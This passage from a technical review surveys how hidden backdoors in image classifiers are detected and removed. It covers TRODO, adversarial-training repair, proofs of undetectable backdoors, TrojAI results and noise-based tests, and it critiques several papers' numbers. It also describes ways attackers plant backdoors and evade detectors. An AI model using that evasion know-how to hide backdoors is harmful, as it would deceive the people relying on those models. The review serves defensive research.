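|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)·A / √( (√2 − 1)²·A² + (A + B)² )

A = ℓ·|P|²

B = √2·K / (e^τ + K)

Here r_P is the part of r along the trigger, K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates clean images. A grows with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, while B shrinks as the margin grows. When A is much larger than B, the right-hand side is about 0.38. This is far above the roughly 0.02 for a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but it still allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two are "very similar", as Mu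 and colleagues describe them.

One repair method alters a set of images with an adversarial attack, labels them correctly and fine-tunes the network on them. If the altered images resemble triggered ones, the network learns not to associate the trigger with the target class. Fine-tuning again on unaltered images restores accuracy.

The method also works without a clean dataset. It first repairs the network using a random sample of the poisoned training data, then compares the logits of the original and repaired networks on every training image. Clean images should get similar logits from both, so the method uses the images with the most similar logits for the next repair and repeats the process.

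| CIFAR-10 trigger | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images | After Mu and colleagues' method, with clean images | The same method, without clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 11.3% |
| Blend | 100% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 99.0% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Input-specific | 99.2% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Warp | 99.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

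With clean images, the repair lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 to 5 points on road signs. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed most of the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet the patch still worked 99% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 2% after the new method.

Differences in the training data probably explain why the repair worked against patches while L∞ training strengthened them. Weng and colleagues trained on images that still linked the patch to the target class, whereas the clean images used for the repair had no such link. The repair worked less well against patches when no clean data was available, which fits this explanation. Mu and colleagues attribute that weaker result to poisoned images that their filter missed. However, a good repair does not prove that the attacked images imitate the trigger. Fine-tuning the same backdoored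 network on adversarial images made with a clean network would show how much any resemblance to the trigger contributes to the repair.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by averaging the weights of the networks from successive rounds. Once the backdoor is gone, the fine-tuning works as normal adversarial training, so the final network resists both kinds of attack. Gao and colleagues' results show that adversarial training can sometimes defend against backdoors when the training data are poisoned, although Niu, Sun and colleagues write that it cannot.

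The tendency of untargeted attacks to reach the target class could help with detection as well as repair. *ABDP* uses untargeted attacks to decide whether a network has a backdoor and to identify its target class. But the evidence is mixed, because Abad and colleagues' untargeted attacks rarely reached the target class of CIFAR-10 networks with warping backdoors. Their results could differ from Mu and colleagues' because Mu and colleagues adjusted their attack's settings for each type of backdoor, which a defender can't do without knowing the type.

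### Detecting backdoors in robust networks

A network with low sensitivity to adversarial attacks may still contain a backdoor. The table shows the share of accuracy that a network loses under attack, calculated with A2D's formula from Weng and colleagues' figures.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: sensitivity / attack success | Adversarial training: sensitivity / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 / 17% | 0.05 / 67% |
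| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 / 64% | 0.38 / 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 / 4% | 0.67 / 65% |

In each row, the network with the more effective backdoor has the lower sensitivity. These numbers come from direct PGD attacks with much smaller limits than A2D's transferred attacks, so A2D's threshold of 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't apply to them. But they show that differences in training can outweigh any effect the backdoor has on sensitivity.

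The attacker that Fares and Nandakumar simulated could not easily exploit this, because training for robustness weakened the backdoor. Differences in setup could explain why Weng and colleagues found the opposite. In their clean-label attack, the triggered training images keep their original labels, so the backdoor doesn't conflict with adversarial training. The perturbation limit used in adversarial training may also matter. Weng and colleagues used only 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but if Fares and Nandakumar's attacker used a limit as large as those in A2D's own attacks, it would have covered almost any trigger. Some attackers therefore have to trade backdoor strength for robustness, but others could still produce a robust backdoored network.

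Robustness may also explain part of Odyssey's poor result on TrojAI's third round. Berta and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing a suspect network with clean ones trained in the same way, since any adversarial training would affect both.

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training may even help trigger inversion. They planted a complex watermark as a trigger in CIFAR-10 networks and used Neural Cleanse to recover and remove it. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the ordinary network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the adversarially trained one. The recovered pattern also looked more like the real watermark in the adversarially trained network.

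The comparison changes both the type of training and the trigger labels, which were wrong for the ordinary networks and correct for the robust ones. It also measures repair, not whether the outlier test would have flagged the networks. Still, adversarial training could plausibly explain the improvement. If it makes a network less responsive to small natural patterns, fewer of them can divert the search from the planted trigger.

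The same change made it harder to find the poisoned images in the training data. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that look for unusual neuron activations within the target class. With wrong labels and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 82% of the images removed by one filter and 100% of those removed by the other were poisoned. With correct labels and adversarial training, the shares were 50% and 48%. Since half of the target class was poisoned, removing images at random would have done about as well.

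### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the detectors so far rely on some measurable difference between clean and backdoored networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such a difference need not exist. They consider an attacker who trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly.

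The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Any polynomial-time detector would then have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

The paper has two main results, which differ in the access they give the defender:

- **Queries only.** For every training procedure, there is a backdoor that a defender who can only query the classifier cannot detect. It is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.
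- **Full access.** For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, a backdoor can remain undetectable even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. This result depends on the difficulty of other well-studied mathematical problems.

The full-access result limits what efficient tests can certify about robustness. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby, so a test that never accepts vulnerable classifiers must reject the backdoored ones. If the test is efficient, it must also reject almost all the honest classifiers, because accepting them noticeably more often would distinguish them from the backdoored ones and contradict undetectability.

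The argument applies only to training methods that allow such a backdoor. If a method's networks pass an efficient and reliable test, the method cannot have an undetectable backdoor within the limit the test covers. The trigger can still lie outside that limit, as with the certified MNIST networks that Weng and colleagues backdoored.

These theorems do not show that the backdoors in ordinary detection experiments are impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted by data poisoning to be detectable in many cases, because existing filters can find traces of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned data. If a training procedure can learn the rule for recognising triggers from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many of these examples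 can run the same procedure to learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. However, Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, and a defender who suspects a backdoor may have no triggered examples to learn from.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defenders also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the training data. If many photographs of planes contain the same small logo, an attacker may have added it, or it may belong to an airline. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so that a defender can search for that feature.

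A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor without detecting it. One option is fine-tuning, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, without changing its answers, so that gradient descent never changes it. A defender would at least notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Another option is to average the network's answers over many noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the trigger's change to the input, clean and triggered inputs get almost the same average. Larger noise makes the answers less accurate, though, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a stronger trigger.

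Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor using only queries to the network. Their guarantees depend on the mathematical structure of the correct labels, not on the network, so an attacker cannot defeat them by changing how the network works.

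## TRODO: attacking images from outside the training data

Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks on images like those in its training data, but protects it much less on other images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (NeurIPS 2024) introduced TRODO, which uses this gap to look for backdoors in networks that may have had adversarial training. TRODO attacks images that belong to none of the network's classes. Because these images have no correct label, the attack is designed to raise the network's confidence about them rather than cause a misclassification. TRODO flags the network if this confidence rises unusually far.

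A backdoored network learns to make confident predictions when the trigger is present, whatever else the image contains. The TRODO team, most of them at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, expect this to leave "blind spots", where the network treats a meaningless image as a familiar one. They first tested this by adding real triggers to images from outside the training data, such as random noise. This raised confidence much more in backdoored networks than in clean ones. A defender does not have the trigger, so TRODO uses PGD to search for another small change with the same effect.

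### From a rise in confidence to a verdict

TRODO needs the network's weights and, in its standard version, a small set of clean images. It distorts each image with three operations in random order: rotating it, warping it, and pasting a piece of it somewhere else. The result still has the colours and textures of the training data but, ideally, no longer shows any of the classes. TRODO measures confidence as the highest class probability and takes ten PGD steps to raise it:

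xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓ maxᵢ pᵢ(xᵗ)) )

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. The score is the average rise, where x* is the image after the last step:

S = average over distorted images x of [ maxᵢ pᵢ(x*) − maxᵢ pᵢ(x) ]

The attack can raise the probability of any class, so TRODO does not search each class separately or assume that the backdoor has a single target.

If the size limit ε is too small, no network's confidence rises much, and if it is too large, every network's does. TRODO sets ε using a surrogate, a clean network that the defender trains on a public dataset. A method based on DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation that raises the surrogate's average confidence on distorted images to 0.5. With ten classes, a network that cannot favor any class gives each a probability of 0.1, so the surrogate's confidence should rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes S 0.4.

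TRODO also uses the surrogate to set the threshold. It converts each rise S to −log(1 − S), which spreads out the values near the maximum of 1, and fits a normal distribution to the surrogate's converted values for individual images. It then sets the threshold so that 50 values drawn from this distribution would all fall below it 95% of the time, which is about three standard deviations above the mean.

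For a ResNet-18, the published threshold is 1.15, which corresponds to an average rise of 0.68. The surrogate's rise of 0.4 converts to 0.51, well below the threshold. If the same attack raises a suspect network's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, S is 0.8, which converts to 1.61, so TRODO flags the network. A rise from 0.1 to 0.75 converts to 1.05, so the network passes.

A threshold set this way reflects how much images differ within one clean network, but false alarms depend on how much clean networks differ from one another, which cannot be measured from a single surrogate. The starting confidence also matters, because real networks are often fairly confident about images they should not recognise. If a backdoored network starts at 0.6, its confidence can rise by at most 0.4, so it would pass as clean.

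Anyone reproducing the method also has to work out whether ε is an L2 or an L∞ limit. The TRODO paper gives ε as 0.048 for a ResNet-18 and defines it as an L2 limit, but its background material describes PGD with an L∞ limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.048 lets each value change by about 12 brightness levels out of 255, while an L2 change of 0.048, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than a quarter of a level.

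### Why robust networks remain exposed

Adversarial training uses attacked versions of the training images. It never includes images that have been rotated, warped and rearranged, so it doesn't penalise the network for becoming confident about them after a small change.

The TRODO paper supports this with results from an earlier study, which measured how well networks' confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the AUC fell from 0.735 without an attack to 0.174 with one. An AUC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar images. The attack altered both kinds of image, so some of the fall may come from lower confidence in familiar ones.

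This explains why the attack still works on robust networks, but detection also requires the attack to work better on backdoored networks than on clean ones. The experiment with real triggers gives some reason to expect this, though it does not show that PGD finds the same blind spots without the trigger. As with A2D, a network could also score high because it is more fragile in general.

TRODO's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. On CIFAR-10 networks, it was 97% accurate with photographs from STL-10 and 79% with clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST networks the order reversed, with 71% for STL-10 and 95% for Fashion-MNIST. The team conclude that images close to the training data work best because they lie nearer the network's decision boundaries. A defender who knows what the network classifies can choose suitable images.

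### A theorem about trigger size

The team also offer a mathematical argument that backdoors make networks more sensitive to attack. They define adversarial risk as the average amount by which the best perturbation of length at most a can raise a model's output h:

R = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ a of h(x + δ) − h(x) ] ≈ a · (average of ‖∇ₓh‖)

Suppose an attacker adds m poisoned examples to n clean ones. Each poisoned example is an ordinary input plus the trigger t, with the same target value as its label. The theorem states that, as the amount of clean data grows,

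R ≥ c · (m/n) · ‖t‖

for some constant c. Adversarial risk would therefore grow at least in proportion to the poisoning rate times the size of the trigger. The theorem covers linear models and two-layer networks, with the latter replaced by a linear approximation around their starting weights. Both train by minimising squared error on labels without noise.

For a small trigger at a low poisoning rate, the bound is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a detectable effect. Formally, the theorem doesn't establish even this bound here, because the paper's definition of "at least in proportion" applies only above an unspecified minimum.

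Large triggers are a problem for the theorem as well, as a simple linear case shows. Let the clean inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction, let the correct label not depend on the trigger's direction, and let the target value be 1. The weight that least squares gives to the trigger's direction is then

(m/n)·‖t‖ / ( 1 + m/n + (m/n)·‖t‖² )

| Trigger length | Weight with 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean | Weight with 1 poisoned example per 100 clean |
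|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

As the trigger gets larger, the weight first grows and then shrinks, because a larger trigger needs less weight to produce the same output. The theorem is therefore wrong that the weight keeps growing in proportion to the trigger's size. The poisoned examples also change how strongly the fit responds in the trigger's direction, which the proof appears to omit.

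The bound also applies to the backdoored model's total risk, not to the difference from a clean model. In the same example, suppose the clean model's weights have length 1. With ten poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and a trigger of length 3, the original weights shrink to length 0.91, because the poisoned examples all have the same label regardless of their other content. The trigger adds a weight of 0.15 at right angles to the original weights, giving a total length of 0.92, so the backdoored model is slightly less sensitive than the clean one.

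In the experiments, TRODO's accuracy hardly depended on the quantities in the theorem. For backdoors with a single target class, it was 88.8% accurate when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images and 90.7% at 10%. A deep network may learn a backdoor almost completely from a few poisoned images, in which case adding more would barely enlarge the blind spot. TRODO was best at detecting colour-reduction triggers, which are hard to see, with an average accuracy of about 99% over five datasets. Its lowest average, about 83%, was for faint noise computed separately for each image.

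### Accuracy with and without adversarial training

The main tests used networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, road signs and PubFig faces. For each dataset, the test set had 160 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each of eight kinds of attack. The team built one collection of networks with ordinary training and another with adversarial training. They tested all-to-one backdoors, which send every class to one target, and all-to-all backdoors, which give each class its own target.

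The table shows average accuracy on ResNet-18 networks. TRODO-Zero, a version for defenders who have none of the training data, distorts images from Tiny ImageNet instead.

| Detector | All-to-one, ordinary training | All-to-one, adversarial training | All-to-all, ordinary training | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.0% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
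| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 47.7% |

TRODO's score on all-to-one backdoors fell 3.4 percentage points when the networks were adversarially trained. The score of MM-BD, which looks for an unusually large gap between logits, fell 17.2 points. The team report a 24.8-point improvement over earlier methods on adversarially trained networks. That figure excludes FreeEagle, whose score fell only four points and ended 15 points below TRODO's.

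The adversarial training in these tests was also mild, using PGD with a limit of 2/255, whereas Weng and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues found that a limit of 4/255 was enough to remove a blended backdoor. A small limit helps keep the backdoors working, which is necessary for the test, but the results are weak evidence about networks that resist stronger attacks.

TRODO's settings depend on the architecture, so the defender must train a new surrogate for each architecture. On vision transformers, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-one backdoors was 82.8% with ordinary training and 82.0% with adversarial training.

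The results also depend on the confidence level the attack must reach on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86% at 0.4, 91% at 0.5, 81% at 0.6 and 88% at 0.7. With 320 networks, chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point difference. The default of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy on four of the five datasets. If the team chose it after seeing these results, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high.

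The TRODO paper tests whether an attacker could evade detection by adding terms to the backdoored network's training loss. One version made the network less confident about familiar images and more confident about unfamiliar ones, which left less room for the adversarial attack to raise its confidence on unfamiliar images. On networks with ordinary training, this lowered TRODO's accuracy to 85.3% for all-to-one backdoors and 82.7% for all-to-all backdoors. The other version was meant to make the network respond the same way to an unfamiliar image before and after the adversarial attack, and it lowered accuracy to 87.1% and 75.9%, respectively.

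The loss printed in the TRODO paper subtracts the cross-entropy between the two responses, so minimising it would push them further apart, which is the opposite of what evasion requires. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, the second result may understate the threat.

### Baselines that score below 50%

A detector that labels every network clean scores 50% on a balanced test set. Several baselines scored far lower on all-to-all backdoors with ordinary training. Neural Cleanse was 23.1% accurate, MNTD 23.8%, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find ones that strongly favour a class, 30.4%.

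On a balanced set, accuracy depends on the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

The team write that they kept the false-alarm rate of ABS at 5%. A detector with that rate would be 47.5% accurate even if it missed every backdoor. ABS was 30.4% accurate, so it must have flagged at least 39% of the clean networks. Neural Cleanse, for which 5% was only the target, must have flagged at least 54%.

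Some detectors could plausibly do a little worse than guessing. For example, the outlier test in Neural Cleanse fails when many classes are targets, so it may flag fewer all-to-all backdoored networks than clean ones. But it would still have to flag most of the clean networks to score 23.1%. Requiring a detector to name the right target class would not explain the score, because that rule can only lower its score on backdoored networks.

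The low figures could also be detection rates on backdoored networks alone, or come from an unbalanced test set. Separate detection and false-alarm rates for each baseline would show which explanation is correct. Without them, the all-to-all comparison is weak evidence of how far TRODO outperforms the baselines. The all-to-one comparison with ordinary training is less affected, since almost all the baselines' scores there are above 50%.

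### Results on TrojAI

The TrojAI networks are a useful check because they were made independently of TRODO. K-Arm, the strongest competitor, is a trigger-inversion method that spends most of its search on the classes that look most promising. It treats the choice of classes as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to work out which slot machines are worth more plays.

| TrojAI round | TRODO | K-Arm | MM-BD |
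|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| 11 | 61.3% | not reported | 51.3% |

K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO in rounds 0, 1 and 3, although it had scored only 65.0% on the TRODO team's all-to-one networks. The type of trigger probably explains much of the difference between K-Arm's results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and the polygons in the early rounds fit that description better than warps or image-specific noise do. TRODO was faster, taking 107 to 194 seconds per network in rounds 0 to 4, compared with 262 to 1,743 for K-Arm.

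Round 3 comes closest here to an outside test of TRODO's main claim, because it resembles round 2 with adversarial training added. TRODO's accuracy was almost the same in both rounds, which supports the claim. But K-Arm's accuracy rose by three points, so adversarial training does not always weaken trigger inversion. UMD's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 61.3%.

In round 11, the September 2022 round, a simple weight classifier had an AUC of 0.99, so the networks contained strong signs of their backdoors. TRODO detected few of the backdoors. The weight classifier learned from example networks from the same round, while TRODO relied on a surrogate.

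### Later comparisons

TRODO did less well in a later paper, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a new detector and compared the two. Four of that paper's six authors had also worked on TRODO, so the comparison is not independent. The tests included several architectures and networks from BackdoorBench, the toolkit used for most of the original tests. Across 33 combinations of dataset and attack, TRODO's accuracy averaged about 79% and ranged from 64.5% to 89.1%.

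TRODO's accuracy changed most for input-specific triggers on road signs, from 99.2% in the first paper to 64.5% in the second. For warps on CIFAR-10, it fell from 100% to 80.0%. The first paper's figures cover only ResNet-18s, while the second's also cover VGGs, vision transformers and ConvNeXts. TRODO depends on settings for each architecture, which could account for part of the difference.

The new detector, DISTIL, returns to trigger inversion but restricts what a trigger can look like. It uses the suspect network's gradients to guide a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The diffusion model tends to produce realistic images, which should keep the search away from ordinary adversarial noise. DISTIL then adds the resulting pattern to other images and measures how strongly it shifts the network's predictions towards the target class.

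DISTIL was 80.4% accurate on round 11, compared with 61.3% for TRODO and 61.7% for K-Arm. With some clean images to help the search, it was 83.9% accurate, but replacing the generator with a direct search over pixels reduced this to 57.4%. On TrojAI's object detectors, DISTIL scored 63.7% and TRODO scored 52.0%, little better than guessing. The TRODO paper had warned that the method would need adjustments for object detection.

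The TRODO figures for all six image-classification rounds are identical in the two papers, so the second set was probably copied from the first. Some baseline figures changed, including MM-BD's accuracy in round 0, which rose from 68.8% to 80.5%, and K-Arm's in round 3, which rose from 79.0% to 82.0% and widened K-Arm's lead over TRODO in that round.

Mirzaei and colleagues also suggest how adversarial training could mislead a trigger search. If the backdoored network has had this training and the clean network has not, a search over pixels may find a pattern that fools the clean network more than the backdoored one. This could push a detector's accuracy below 50%, but it would not explain the low scores on networks with ordinary training.

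Other teams have tested MM-BD and got weaker results than the TRODO team did. Yu and colleagues ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, most of them also from BackdoorBench. It detected 38.7% of the backdoors and flagged 21.4% of the clean networks, even after they adjusted its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean networks, these rates would give 59% accuracy, compared with the 79.3% that the TRODO team reported for MM-BD on all-to-one backdoors. Yu and colleagues did not test TRODO.

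*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a contest hosted by Sharif University of Technology, with MM-BD about 60% accurate at separating clean from backdoored networks. Contestants had 1% of the training data and one minute per network, and did not know the type of attack. Nafisi and colleagues raised the accuracy to 78%, partly by starting the search from a network's internal features for real images instead of from noise. The winning team reached 79%.

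In its own tests, TRODO had an accuracy of 88.5% for all-to-one backdoors on the same architecture, a PreAct ResNet-18. This figure is not directly comparable with the contest score, because the contest used a private set of networks and a strict time limit. But the contest score is a better guide to what a defender can expect, since contestants could not use those networks to choose their settings.

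Detection may be even harder without any training data. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports that existing data-free detectors failed on most pre-trained models in a benchmark of more than 30,000 networks. TRODO-Zero is a data-free detector, and its 79.4% accuracy was measured only on networks that its developers trained.

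## Telling a triggered input from a noisy one

The model-level detectors Cassandra, A2D and TRODO assume that adversarial perturbations change a backdoored network's predictions more easily than a clean network's. Many input-level tests assume almost the opposite, that an image with a trigger keeps its label under perturbations that would change a clean image's label. The two assumptions are compatible because they concern different images. The model-level detectors perturb images without the trigger, which may lie closer to a decision boundary in a backdoored network than in a clean one. In input-level tests, the image may already carry the trigger, and a strong trigger moves it far past the boundary into the target class.

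### Distances on both sides of the boundary

Suppose an image lies 3 units from the region of class t in a clean network. A backdoor with target t moves the boundary, so the same image is now 1 unit away. The trigger moves the image 4 units straight across the boundary, which puts it 3 units inside the target class. In the clean network, a perturbation of length 2 toward the boundary would not change the clean image's label. In the backdoored network, it would change the clean image's label but not the triggered image's.

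If the clean image is a distance a from the boundary and the trigger moves it a distance s, the triggered image is s − a inside the target class. It is more robust than the clean image only if s is greater than 2a. A trigger that barely works leaves the image close to the boundary, but training usually produces a larger margin because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about the poisoned images.

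In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images and estimated the radius within which each image keeps its label. The table gives the average radius for four of their six triggers.

| Dataset | Clean | White square | Blended picture | Coffee mug | Near-invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.648 |
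| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.880 | 0.596 |
| Road signs | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.882 | 0.239 |
| House numbers | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Flowers | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.875 | 0.269 |

The triggered images had the larger radius in every case except the near-invisible pattern on road signs. The value 0.893 recurs with almost no spread, so it is probably the largest radius the procedure could return.

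The MDTD detector uses FGSM, or a repeated version of it, to find the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label, which estimates the input's distance to the decision boundary. It flags inputs whose distance is unusual compared with those of 500 clean images. With the repeated version on CIFAR-10, it detected 71% of images with the white square and at least 95% of those with each of the other triggers. It also flagged 13–17% of clean images.

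On flowers, the detector flagged only 4% of images with the white square, compared with 13% of clean images. Rajabi and colleagues point out that the dataset contains white flowers, which could hide a white square. The spread of the clean images' radii, which had a standard deviation of 0.173, may also matter. If the radii followed a normal distribution, a threshold that tolerates 15% false alarms would be 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.29, and the detector would miss the average triggered image, at 0.189.

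An attacker can also reduce the margin on purpose. Rajabi and colleagues simulated an attacker who gives triggered training images their correct label half the time, so that the network becomes less sure of the target class. They score a detector by the harmonic mean of its detection rate and the share of clean images it passes. For the white square on CIFAR-10, this score fell from 0.77 to 0.16, although the trigger still worked 71% of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 80%. For the other five triggers, the score fell by at most 0.22. They consider such attacks impractical because the trigger works less often, but a 71% success rate could be enough for many attackers.

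### Why random noise is a weak attack

Many tests use random noise instead of a gradient attack, but random noise is much weaker. In a linear classifier with score w·x + b, a perturbation of L2 length ε along the gradient w changes the score by ε‖w‖, the largest change possible at that length.

Now take a perturbation r of the same length in a random direction. Rotate the axes so that the first one points along w. Only the first coordinate of r affects the score, and the change is ‖w‖·r₁. The squares of all d coordinates add up to ε², and no direction is special, so the average of r₁² is ε²/d. The typical change is therefore

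ε‖w‖ / √d

which is √d times smaller than the attack's. The factor is 28 for an MNIST digit, as in the comparison of FGSM with random signs on the clean 784-pixel model. It is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Random noise must therefore be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a label. In an example with 2,500 input dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier tolerates uniform noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The full factor of √2,500 = 50 does not apply because the noise is allowed to change the label in only 1% of draws, and rare draws can move the score further than typical ones. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that if an attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d input dimensions,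 the factor is √(d/m). An attacker searching a subspace with 1% as many dimensions as the input therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the smallest one.

Adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of an input's d coordinates moves the input a distance of about σ√d. Only about 1/√d of that distance is along the gradient of a linear score, so the noise changes the score about as much as an attack of length σ.

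### Confident answers to pure noise

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, used noise to look for backdoors in whole models. They add Gaussian noise of rising strength to images and record how often the network is confident about the result. The titration score is

T = (number of noisy images whose highest class probability exceeds γ) / (number of noisy images)

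where γ is 0.95 or 0.99. The name comes from chemistry, where a titration adds a solution little by little until a reaction occurs. If 190 of 1,000 noisy images get a top probability above 0.95, the score is 19%. Plotted against σ, it rose quickly in backdoored networks and slowly in clean ones. Pure noise gave nearly the same curves as noisy images, so the test needs no data. It also needs no gradients, and it counts confident answers instead of lost accuracy, which A2D's sensitivity measures.

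The score rises because the target class acts as a sink. Erichson and colleagues showed this by tracking the average logits of individual images as σ rose from 0 to 10. The averages hardly moved in a clean network but drifted towards the target class in a network backdoored with a 3-by-3 patch trigger.

Under the linear formula, noise is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it, so the average change is zero and no sink appears. Erichson and colleagues confirmed that the formula describes the spread of the logits well for weak noise, so the sink must be a nonlinear effect.

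A unit that outputs zero for negative inputs shows how this could happen. If noise gives the unit a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.4, because the negative inputs no longer cancel the positive ones. Noise four times as strong raises the average to 1.6. If the unit detects the trigger and its output adds to the target class's logit, stronger noise raises that logit further. Other classes have similar units, but the trigger's units may have the most influence because a trigger has to override everything else in the image.

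The same nonlinearity is the reason for computing gradients after adding noise, which can switch on a trigger-detecting unit that is inactive on clean images. For each pixel, Erichson and colleagues take the largest derivative of any logit with respect to any colour channel:

ḡᵢⱼ = max over k and c of ∂Z_k(x + ση) / ∂xᵢⱼ꜀

Here i and j give the pixel's position, c is the colour channel, k is the class and η is the noise. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the largest values were in the lower-right corner, where the patch had been.

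The table gives titration scores for pure noise at γ = 0.95. The patch was the 3-by-3 square, with different brightnesses and target classes.

| Dataset and network | σ | Clean network | Networks with a patch backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11% | 66–97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 19% | 94–100% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96–100% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0% | 99–100% |
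| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 44–100% |

The team also trained 15 networks with a watermark as the trigger, and all scored 100%. Each measurement took less than two seconds.

Any threshold between 19% and 43% would have separated all 35 backdoored networks from the five clean ones. However, Erichson and colleagues chose σ for each kind of network by inspecting the curves for a value where the clean and backdoored networks differed greatly. A defender with one suspect network cannot make this comparison, and the chosen values range from 4 to 100. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and five clean networks are too few to estimate one.

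Another of the paper's experiments suggests that a clean network could look backdoored if its training was stopped too soon. Early in training, a clean ResNet-18 had a titration curve that rose with σ, and the curve flattened as training went on.

The best evidence that the titration score responds to the backdoor comes from triggers too faint for the network to learn. As Erichson and colleagues made the trigger brighter, its success rate and the score jumped at about the same brightness. Wrong labels in the training data are therefore not enough to raise the score.

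### Blending an input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an early input-level test, relies on the trigger's strength to expose it. The test blends each incoming image with many clean images and checks the network's predictions for the blends. In the paper's example, a clean 8 blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets several different labels. When the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the network labels every blend a 7.

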